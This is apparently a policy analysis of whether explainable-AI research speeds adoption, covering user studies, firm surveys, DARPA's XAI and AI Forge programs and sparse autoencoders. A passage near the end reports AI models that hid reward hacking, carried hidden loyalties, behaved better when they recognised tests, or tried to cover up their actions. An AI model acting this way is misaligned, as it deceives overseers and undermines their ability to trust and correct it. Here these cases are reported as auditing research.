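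*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in an experiment with 240 people, who judged whether used cars had fair prices. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw explanations in ordinary language, and some saw separate assessments the AI had made from the car's photographs and from its specifications. The last column of the table applies the formula to an imaginary AI that is right only half the time, assuming people would accept and reject its advice at the rates measured in the experiment.

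| Added to the advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the AI were right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% | 62% → 65% | 55% → 56% |
| Separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% | 63% → 65% | 56% → 55% |

Explanations improved accuracy, mostly because people accepted more right advice. People also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but the difference wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made people better or worse at catching errors. Someone who had accepted every recommendation would have been right 75 percent of the time, well above the accuracy of any of these groups.

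The separate assessments had a clearer drawback. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same conclusion, people who could see this accepted right advice more often (80.0 percent versus 70.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0 percent versus 37.5). They treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the two assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the disagreement made no difference.

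Mishra and colleagues suggest that people learned how the AI had reached its answer but got no new evidence about the car. For example, "the low mileage supports this price" may sound convincing whether or not the price is fair. They also cite research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust. An explanation can therefore make people feel that they understand a decision without helping them judge whether it is right. This may be especially likely with language models, which can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one.

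A meta-analysis suggests that these failures are common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

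People with AI still usually did better than people without it. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as text. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, perhaps because those people were better judges of when to accept its advice. The adoption argument mostly concerns decisions supported by an accurate AI, where the results were worst.

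### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer the best defence of explanations against this evidence. They argue that people decide whether checking advice is worth the effort, rather than simply being gullible. Many explanations make no difference because checking them is about as much work as doing the task.

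A simplified version of their argument needs only a few quantities. Suppose the advice is wrong with probability $p$, and accepting a wrong answer costs the user $L$. Accepting everything then costs her $pL$ on average. If doing the task herself costs $C_{\text{task}}$ in effort and checking the explanation costs $C_{\text{check}}$, and either would catch every error, then the explanation makes her start checking only when

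$$C_{\text{check}} < pL < C_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose an AI's advice is wrong one time in five and each mistake costs a user $5, so accepting all of it costs her $1 on average. If doing the task herself takes $2 worth of effort, she won't do it. An explanation changes her behaviour if checking it takes 50 cents' worth of effort, but not if it takes $1.50. If the task takes only 30 cents' worth of effort, she will do it herself and doesn't need the explanation.

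The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. A suggested path through a maze is easy to check, because a path to the wrong exit has to cross a wall. Explanations didn't reduce over-reliance when the mazes were easy, which matches much of the earlier research, but they did when the mazes were hard. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much money people could earn for a correct answer.

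This account explains several of the other results. Sentiment in a beer review is easy to judge directly, so highlighted words save little effort. The apartment model's calculation gave people more to read and no quick way to check the price. In the matching experiment, highlighting shared passages saved effort, and it helped. The account also explains why people may check less as AI improves, because a smaller $p$ makes each check less worthwhile. Checking less can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but it is dangerous when most of the harm falls on someone other than the user, such as an applicant hurt by a loan officer's mistake.

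Mazes are an especially favourable case for explanations, though. A loan officer who sees that missed payments contributed −0.40 to a score can check that the applicant missed payments, but not whether the applicant would repay the loan, which is what she needs to know. Explanations should help more when they contain evidence that a person can check the AI's answer against, such as the sentence in a contract that supports a summary of it.

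The clinicians' results are harder to reconcile with the theory. When a heat map highlights an irrelevant part of an X-ray, a doctor should easily see that the model may be wrong, yet the maps gave clinicians little protection against biased models. They may not have known what an irrelevant highlight meant, in which case checking wasn't easy for them. This is plausible, given how much training the StarCraft players needed, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If researchers measure how hard checking was only after an explanation has failed, they can always conclude that it was too hard.

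An alternative is to force people to check the AI's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own before they see it. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which such measures reduced over-reliance but took more effort. An employer could impose this rule on loan officers, but it would use up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

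Most papers on explanation methods probably include no test with users. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They narrowed these to 253 by searching for phrases such as "human experiment", "user feedback" or "end-user evaluation". Three people read each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original total, had tested their methods on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30 or 40 percent.

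The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7 percent. The researchers read only the 253 papers that matched their second search, and counted the other 18,001 as having no human test. That search's phrases didn't include "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. The search would apparently miss the abstract by Bansal and colleagues, who tested 1,626 people and called their experiments "user studies".

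Suh and colleagues note that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers that tested explanations with people, the share would still be only 7 percent. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated explanations with users. The survey is probably a better guide to the work that gets most attention, because it didn't depend on finding a few phrases in an abstract.

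Not every paper needs such a test. A paper on a faster way to calculate Shapley values, for instance, needs a proof and a speed measurement instead. The keyword search counted papers like that alongside those that claim to help users, so some of the papers without a test did not need one. Among the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts mentioned people in this way, 54 percent had run a test.

Many of those tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many just asked participants whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously bad alternative. These methods measure plausibility at best. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to include wrong advice and count how often people reject it.

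## Was missing explanation what kept AI from being used?

Missing explanation probably wasn't what kept most organisations from using AI. When governments and companies ask firms why they don't use AI, the most common answer is that they see no use for it, usually followed by a lack of skills or knowledge. Firms rarely cite missing explanations, partly because surveys rarely offer that answer. Missing explanation is a more plausible barrier in lending and medicine, where somebody may have to justify a decision to the person it affects.

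### The reasons firms give

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses about AI and asked those with no plans to use it in the next six months why not. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded to the survey, a response rate of around 10 percent.

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports answers from one state, where the rate of AI use is close to the national average. About 63 percent of the North Carolina businesses said AI was not applicable to them. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security followed at 22 percent each. Another 13 percent thought the technology wasn't mature enough, 7 percent found it too expensive and 6 percent lacked skilled staff. The department published only selected answers,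 so a less common one could be missing. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that "not applicable" was also the leading reason nationally in the Bureau's first survey of this kind, two years earlier.

For the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers asked 3,500 firms, 700 of which already used AI, what prevented or had previously prevented them from adopting it. Firms then rated how significant each barrier was. The last column of the table multiplies the two results to estimate the share of all firms for which a barrier was very significant.

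| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of those, rated it very significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use | 71% | 43% | 31% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 38% | 18% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 29% | 17% |
| Too complex to integrate | 29% | 39% | 11% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 39% | 11% |
| Cost | 23% | 46% | 11% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 45% | 10% |

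Across all firms, having no use for AI was a very significant barrier about three times as often as ethical concerns were. The government describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because 80 percent of the firms that named them rated them somewhat or very significant, but few firms named them.

The list of answers did not include a lack of explanations. Firms could choose "other", and 5 percent did, but a firm worried about opacity might have chosen ethical concerns or unclear regulation instead. For example, one company told the interviewers it wondered whether AI was inherently biased in hiring.

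Software developers are probably more aware than most people of how opaque these models are. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reports why 38 practitioners didn't use generative AI for their work. About 23 percent lacked the skills or time, 21 percent had no need for it, and 19 percent thought it wasn't good enough. Security came next at 13 percent. The study doesn't list missing explanations as a reason, but a sample of 38 could easily miss an uncommon reason.

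A more serious limitation is that most of these surveys ask about AI in general. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to draft letters but has rejected a diagnostic model because its doctors couldn't understand it. The Census Bureau would count the hospital as an AI user and wouldn't ask why it doesn't use AI, so the results would omit its reason for rejecting the model. Opacity could therefore be keeping organisations from using particular systems, even though it rarely keeps them from using AI altogether.

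### Worries that don't stop people

A firm that sees no use for AI has little reason to think about explanations, so "not applicable" may hide objections that would come up later. British firms that planned to adopt AI are a better test, because most had presumably found a use for it. They most often named limited skills (68 percent) and a lack of tools (54 percent). Unclear regulation came next at 43 percent, well above the 28 percent for all firms. Some of the firms that named it might have been unsure whether they would have to explain the system's decisions, but the survey doesn't show how many.

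*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Decision-Making Process* (2025) reports the result most favourable to DARPA's argument. When asked about the risks of AI, 62 percent of respondents named difficulty in interpreting its decisions. High operating costs came second, at 22.8 percent. However, this question was about risks, and a manager can believe that a system is hard to interpret and still buy it. A separate question covered the barriers that people had met when implementing AI.

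People use AI that they don't fully trust. Bluevine, which provides accounts for small businesses, surveyed 942 American owners and financial decision-makers in April 2026. KESQ's *3/4 of small businesses don't trust AI for basic tasks* (2026) reports that 74 percent were using or testing AI, while 78 percent didn't fully trust it to do even low-level tasks unsupervised. These figures add up to 152 percent, so at least 52 percent of respondents were in both groups. Respondents most often named data security (33 percent) and doubts about accuracy (31 percent) as what kept them from using AI more deeply.

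Firms that doubt AI's accuracy seem to want a good track record. Some of the British companies with no plans to adopt AI wanted to see it succeed at similar businesses first. One wanted "more confidence in its reliability and accuracy". *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, a survey of 1,320 small and medium-sized firms, lists the barriers as cost, skills and a need for proof that the technology works.

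Answers like these don't show what firms would do if they had explanations. Firms may also find it easier to admit that they haven't found a use for AI than that they don't understand it. A supplier could test whether explanations affect adoption by offering some customers a system with explanations and others the same system without them, then comparing how many in each group bought it and how many were still using it a year later.

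### What the spread of generative AI shows

OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, although no one, including OpenAI, can fully explain why its models produce a particular answer. The share of US businesses using AI also rose, from 17.7 percent in January 2026 to 21.7 percent in July, according to WeWork's analysis of Census Bureau data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. By the start of October it was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

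These figures come from a broader question than the Bureau used to ask. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, warns that the two series aren't comparable. The change can't explain the rise during 2026, though, because firms were answering the new question throughout. The figures also give small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use at 18 percent of firms around the start of 2026, but 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight.

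The Bureau counts every kind of AI, but much of the AI in use is generative. In the data North Carolina published, employees used generative AI for work at 20.8 percent of US businesses and AI of any kind at 22.6 percent. If businesses had generally refused to use systems they couldn't understand, these numbers would be much lower. Wide use therefore didn't require a faithful account of how a model reaches its answers, although use might have grown faster with one.

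A chatbot can fluently explain why it recommended a supplier, but its explanation need not describe what the model computed. Such explanations may well have made people more willing to use chatbots. If so, a defender of the adoption argument could say that explanation mattered. But this would be evidence that plausible explanations help adoption, and would not support paying for research on faithful ones.

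A simpler reason for the spread of generative AI is that people can check much of what it produces. Bonney and colleagues found that writing and editing was its most common use, at 85 percent. A manager who asks for an email to a late-paying customer can read the draft and fix it without knowing anything about the model. In the British survey, 84 percent of the firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its output. This fits with what Vasconcelos and colleagues found, that people catch more of an AI's mistakes when checking is easy. It isn't easy to check a prediction that a borrower will default.

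Wide use also doesn't mean that the systems are reliable or even very useful. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. People may accept an opaque tool for occasional drafting and summarising but refuse to let one decide who gets a mortgage.

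The figures by industry don't resolve this. Kent Applied puts AI use in health care and social assistance at 27.6 percent, slightly above the average for all businesses, so the sector as a whole isn't lagging. But that figure would include a dental practice that uses a chatbot to write appointment reminders, a task that doesn't require explainable AI.

### When somebody has to give reasons

Credit is the best example of a field where AI can't be used without explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, and "the model gave you a low score" is not a specific reason. A lender that can't work out why its model refused an applicant can't meet this duty, however well the model predicts defaults. Test results show how often the model is right, but not why it refused a particular applicant.

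Lenders seem to have found ways to meet such demands, since four in five British financial firms using AI in 2024 had some explanation method. This partly supports the adoption argument, because a bank might have had to give up an opaque model without SHAP or a similar method. But the law creates demand for reasons that a regulator will accept, and those may not accurately describe how the model made its decision.

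Professionals who answer personally for their decisions also have more to lose. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) cites research in which judges and air traffic controllers raised substantial concerns about how AI would affect reliability, trust and responsibility in their work. A British architecture practice asked the government's interviewers who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. An explanation could help the architect find the mistake before construction, but it wouldn't settle who pays, which would take something like a contract in which the supplier accepts liability.

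Even in medicine, workers often face more basic obstacles. Of 761 Nigerian health workers in *Prepared Or Unprepared?* (2026), 84.7 percent named lack of training as a barrier to clinical AI, 71.1 percent poor infrastructure and 61.0 percent cost. Ethical concerns, including liability, came fifth, but 52.9 percent still named them, so liability could become the main obstacle in a hospital that already has trained staff, reliable electricity and money for the software.

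Opacity did stop a deployment in a 1990s pneumonia project, which Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on it, described with colleagues in 2015. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it correctly ranked the first as higher risk 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression.

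Another model, made of readable rules and trained on the same data, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home could have killed some of them. The researchers could delete the rule from the readable model, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network had learned. They judged the network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression instead.

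This is exactly the obstacle DARPA later described, and the researchers were right to treat it as one. But the network's accuracy on past patients had made it look more useful than it was, so this was only partly a case of a good system going unused. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as the opaque ones they tried. It needed no separate explanation, unlike most of what the XAI program's critics and users now associate with the term.

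Evidence of performance was enough for the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise IDx-DR in April 2018. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a study of 900 patients at primary care clinics, it correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 percent of those without it. Clinics can use it without a specialist to interpret the images. Its output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye doctor or to test again in a year, with no reasons specific to the patient.

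IDx-DR was partly transparent to its designers, who had built in separate detectors for known signs of the disease. Its task also suited this kind of approval. Eye specialists could establish the right answer for every patient in the study, and a false alarm usually leads only to an extra appointment. The pneumonia researchers couldn't establish the right answer from their records, which didn't show how the asthma patients would have done at home. A trial could have shown this, but only by putting patients at risk.

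Many hospitals have accepted much less evidence than the FDA did. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites research showing that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models by 2023. Only 61 percent of those hospitals had evaluated the models for accuracy, and 44 percent for bias. Some of the models may have been simple enough for staff to understand, and some hospitals may have relied on the supplier's tests. Still, about a quarter of all US hospitals were using models whose accuracy they had not evaluated themselves.

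## What does the record predict for new interpretability funding?

The US government is again paying for research on the argument that people will use more AI once they understand it better. The main example is AI Forge, a program that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in June 2026. Judging by the results of earlier funding, AI Forge will probably produce useful tools for people who test AI models but do little to speed up adoption.

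### The new money

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working when somebody attacks it). The plan's reasoning is that developers often can't explain why a large language model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

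This is the adoption argument with an extra step. In its old budget sentence, DARPA argued that explanations lead to confidence, while the White House argued that explanation helps people predict a system, which leads them to use it. The new version is more precise, but the added step can also fail, because people can often predict a system without understanding it. A pilot who has seen an autopilot handle 10,000 landings can reasonably predict the next one without knowing how the autopilot works.

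DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), states the program's hypothesis that "pre-competitive" research, which rival companies can all use, "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". NSF used the same sentence. Calling this a hypothesis is an improvement on 2017, since a hypothesis can turn out to be wrong, but neither agency described a test of it. DARPA's report on the research problems, also titled *AI Forge*, lists new techniques, shared tools, common standards, credible benchmarks and a lasting partnership with companies as signs of success. DARPA could achieve all of these without any agency adopting AI sooner.

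DARPA drew partly on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Five of the fifteen problems in the report concern interpretability:

- Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and use them to predict how it will behave under stress.
- Trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
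- Generate explanations automatically for different kinds of user, and keep checking that they are correct.
- Work out why an AI agent, a system that plans and uses software tools on its own, took a particular series of actions.
- Judge scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes planned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards a year. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, including overhead. Teams list their computing costs separately.

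The Pentagon announced a total of $40 million for AI Forge in an October 2026 release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* gives the same figure. Neither account gives the number of years or divides the money among research areas. If all of it went to projects at the first round's limit, it would pay for 26. If interpretability's share of the money matched its share of the problems, five of fifteen, it would get about $13 million, compared with about $47 million for the XAI program's first three years. AI Forge will therefore probably spend much less on explanation than XAI did.

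Universities sent nearly 130 responses, which DARPA took as validation of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program, but which are better evidence that universities want research money. By late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge* listed the first round as closed, and the program's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The program's council may have chosen some projects that the site did not list, because universities negotiate their contracts after selection.

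DARPA had promised to revise the problems every six months, and the first revision was substantial. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine problems in four areas. The new area, AI assurance, covers evidence that a system deserves trust for a particular mission. Only two problems now come under interpretability: predicting failures as they emerge and finding their causes. DARPA moved the problem of judging AI-generated science to assurance. Neither interpretability heading mentions explanations for different kinds of user. If this is a real change of aim, DARPA has moved from reassuring users towards finding faults, a change the evidence supports. According to the site, the next schedule was due on 23 October.

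Other parts of the Action Plan have also produced more documents than results. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by late August the government had completed a public output for 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out another 54. Most of the evidence for this progress was documents such as guidance, requests for information and program announcements.

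### How AI Forge compares with the XAI program

| | XAI program, 2017–2021 | AI Forge, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Analysts and operators who depend on a system's output | Operators, auditors and officials who certify systems |
| Access to leading models | Teams mostly built or chose their own models, including game-playing agents | DARPA promises access to leading companies' models, through cloud services in the first round |
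| Causes and faithfulness | No separate measure of faithfulness | Testable claims about causes, and continuous checks on automated explanations |
| Tests with people | User studies with about 12,700 participants, run by the researchers | "Mission-relevant" benchmarks, with no stated requirement for controlled user studies |
| Who takes over the results | A public repository, then the Pentagon's AI office for one toolkit | Anyone, under open-source licences; defence agencies take part from the start, but DARPA names nobody to maintain the tools |
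| Length of a project | Up to four years | One year |

DARPA's treatment of faithfulness is the clearest sign that it has learned something. Ten years after inviting bidders to "rationalize" a system's reasoning, it warned that automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. It also complained that many current methods show only that a feature "mattered", and asked for testable claims about causes. DARPA now writes of "justified confidence", whereas its old budgets mentioned only confidence.

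DARPA has left bidders to decide how to check an explanation. This is easy in the loan example, because an auditor can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. It is much harder when an agent has taken 400 actions over six hours and the proposed cause is something it read in the second hour. If an auditor reran the agent without that text, its actions might differ for other reasons, so the auditor would have to run both versions many times.

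AI Forge looks weaker than its predecessor, the XAI program, on testing with people. The XAI program's managers concluded above all that carefully designed user studies were needed. DARPA now wants benchmarks. These can show that a tool finds a fault in a model, but not that an operator who sees the tool's output will reject bad advice.

Access to models could also be more limited than it sounds. An ordinary cloud service lets a researcher send prompts and read answers, but not inspect or change the network's internal activity. Prompts and answers are enough for DARPA's problem of tracing failures from the outside. Finding the internal causes of a decision requires a special arrangement with the company or a model with public weights, and the best public models may behave differently from the ones an agency would buy.

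DARPA has made some sensible preparations for transition. AI Forge's government sponsors include the Army, the Navy and the Pentagon's AI office, which took over XAITK. This fits the federal auditors' finding that contact with likely recipients helps research get into use. DARPA also asked universities for evidence of past transitions, such as licensed inventions or technology that a military program had adopted. But a team will have only 12 months before it demonstrates its results to the program's council, whereas Kitware spent four years in the XAI program before it built the first version of XAITK.

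### Do the newer methods describe models better?

Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look inside language models. The activity of one layer in such a model is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each number helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. For a layer's activity $x$, it computes

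$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_2f + b_2$$

and its training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$$

where $f$ is the longer list, $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild the original from it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for active entries. The list might have 16,000 entries, of which 50 are active on a given word. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry, called a feature, and label it "legal language" or "flattery". They can then switch the feature off and see what the model does differently, much as Bau and colleagues did with the tree units in their church pictures.

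An explanation built this way can still be unfaithful. The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, and the missing part may matter to the decision. The labels are also guesses from examples, so they can be plausible but wrong. A feature labelled "flattery" might really respond to exclamation marks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The researchers wanted to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions. They compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the layer's original activity, fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better, especially on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

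*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from researchers mostly at Stanford University, used two open Google models to compare methods for detecting whether a text involves a given concept and for making a model write about that concept. One of the best detection methods simply subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. No method was better at making the model write about the concept than asking for it in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

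Choosing features more carefully can reduce the gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering worked two to three times better and became competitive with some methods that learn from labelled examples. A prompt is still a good first thing to try for a developer who only wants the model to write about a concept.

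In all these comparisons, the researchers had already picked the concept, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no examples to label. The engineer whose arthritis model relied on a hospital's tag had the same problem, and the older saliency maps did little to help. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it could in principle show the auditor something she hadn't thought to look for.

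Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this idea in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, didn't find it.

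This is a good test of faithfulness because the researchers knew the answer, but it doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. The successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, and the unsuccessful team had neither. A fair comparison would give two groups of auditors the same data and time, and let only one group look inside the model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator tried to find the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for questioning it only from outside. Some tools did well when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the investigator. Similarly, in the apartment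 experiment, people who could see a model's calculation understood it better but didn't make better use of it.

Developers have also started to use these methods on models before releasing them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal features linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, which would be hard to learn from its answers alone. But suppressing features can also damage a model in other ways, which could explain some of the extra misbehaviour.

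Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes rare cases in which earlier versions tried to cover up what they had done. Features that researchers had labeled as related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was aware of deceiving people, even where its written reasoning left that unclear. The features support that conclusion only if their labels are right.

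These audits are real use by developers, the second level of adoption, and they cover models that many people rely on. But Anthropic was examining its own products, and outsiders without access to the internals can't repeat the work. It also didn't compare the audits with others that used equal resources but no interpretability. And it developed and applied these methods without being persuaded by a program like AI Forge. DARPA justifies AI Forge by saying that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. Auditing one's own model before release isn't a good example of such a problem, though tracing a failure in a system that an agency bought from someone else might be.

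Researchers using the newer methods more often change a model's internals and test against known answers, which is an important advantage. But there is still little evidence that the newer methods beat simpler ones when both are available.

### Forecasts for the four claims

The adoption argument contains four separate claims, so each has its own forecast below. The probabilities are rough judgements, and all four forecasts run to the end of 2030.

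| Claim | Forecast | Probability | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity keeps useful systems out of use | When a survey lets agencies choose "we can't explain its outputs" as a barrier, it won't be among the three most common answers | 70% | A broad survey of agencies in which it is |
| Research can produce faithful explanations | A publicly funded method that looks inside language models will find at least one kind of planted fault more reliably than outside testing at the same cost | 65% | Independent tests in which outside testing does as well for every kind of fault |
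| People who see explanations will rely on AI more appropriately | In most controlled trials, explanations won't make operators reject wrong advice significantly more often than a confidence score does | 75% | Significant gains in most trials that use professionals and include wrong advice |
| Deployed systems will take up the funded methods | No public document will show operators of a deployed system routinely seeing explanations from a method that began in AI Forge | 80% | A manual, contract or product screen that shows one |

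The forecast about opacity rests mainly on surveys in which firms said they had no use for AI or lacked the skills. Confidence is only 70 percent because defence may be different. An officer who has to justify a strike needs reasons, but a shop owner writing advertisements doesn't. The AI officers at DARPA's workshop also agreed that interpretability was a priority. But the Action Plan had already named interpretability as one of the program's three subjects before they met, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been asked an open question.

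The forecast for faithfulness is favourable because the bar is low. Researchers can already find some planted faults, and a method needs to beat outside testing on only one kind of fault. The chance of a method that beats outside testing for most kinds of fault in a leading company's model is only about 15 percent. The *AuditBench* results are the main reason for caution. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident during training.

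The forecast about reliance has the most evidence, since explanations made no significant difference on average across more than a hundred experiments. It applies to operators who see an explanation while they make a decision. Professional model testers have more time and training, and there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that good trials will show that interpretability tools help them find more faults. The result will depend a lot on how testers learn to use the tools, as Oregon State's trial of a set procedure suggests.

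The deployment forecast is based on XAITK, which reached the Pentagon's testers but shows no sign of reaching operators. DARPA's revised problems also suit testers and investigators better than people in the field. The chance that developers outside the original team will use at least one AI Forge tool is much higher, about 75 percent, because the program requires permissive licences and its sponsors want such tools. The deployment forecast could look right when it is wrong, because secret systems leave no public documents.

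Multiplying the chances that each claim holds up (30, 65, 25 and 20 percent) gives about 1 percent for the whole argument. That is too low for the chance that AI Forge will speed adoption, because the claims aren't independent and agencies could adopt AI faster by another route. For example, better tools might help testers approve a system in three months instead of nine, even if no operator ever saw an explanation. A 10 to 15 percent chance that anyone will demonstrate a measurable effect on adoption seems more reasonable. The chance that some effect exists is higher, but nobody will be able to detect a small one without a comparison group.

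### Objections to these forecasts

One program is a very small sample. Suppose a funder knows nothing about how often such programs succeed and treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ programs, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no past programs to go on, the estimated chance that a new program succeeds is one half. Counting XAI as a single failure lowers it only to one third, and one could reasonably count XAI as a partial success. The small number of programs is a good reason to doubt the forecast about deployment, which relies on a handful of cases, but a poor reason to doubt the forecasts about opacity and reliance, which rely on surveys of thousands of firms and experiments by many unconnected research teams.

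Another objection is that basic research takes a long time to become useful. Shapley published his rule for dividing credit in 1953, and SHAP, which is based on it, appeared 64 years later. The XAI program helped fund research that switched off units in an image network, and companies now audit language models partly by changing a component and observing the output. An assessment in 2021 that counted only deployed products would have missed the value of that research.

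This is true, but it supports a different kind of funding. If the benefits of interpretability are 10 or 20 years away, the government should pay for it with long general grants like those behind SHAP, rather than one-year projects that end in a demonstration. The objection also needs a time limit, because without one no result could count against the hypothesis that the research speeds adoption.

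The most convincing objection is that today's methods and users are different. DARPA's typical user in 2016 was an analyst deciding whether to believe a flag on a video. The person using interpretability at an AI company in 2026 is a researcher who can spend days on one model and test any explanation that looks doubtful. The best defence of explanations against the discouraging user studies was that they help when they are easy to check, and this researcher is much better equipped to check them. The forecasts therefore give testers better odds than operators. Operators may be worse off than in 2016, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any answer.

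Finally, interpretability may deserve funding for reasons unrelated to adoption. It might reveal that a model deceives its users, or help scientists find new ideas. DARPA, for example, hopes that researchers could examine models trained on scientific data and extract ideas that people haven't had yet. The evidence on adoption gives no reason to cut funding for either purpose.

The record gives funders a reason to state their purpose honestly, because safety and adoption can conflict. The pneumonia researchers' decision not to use their most accurate network was a success for safety, but a funder who counted deployments would have recorded a failure. A team that expects its next grant to depend on adoption also has a reason to play down a serious fault.

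### Conditions for funding

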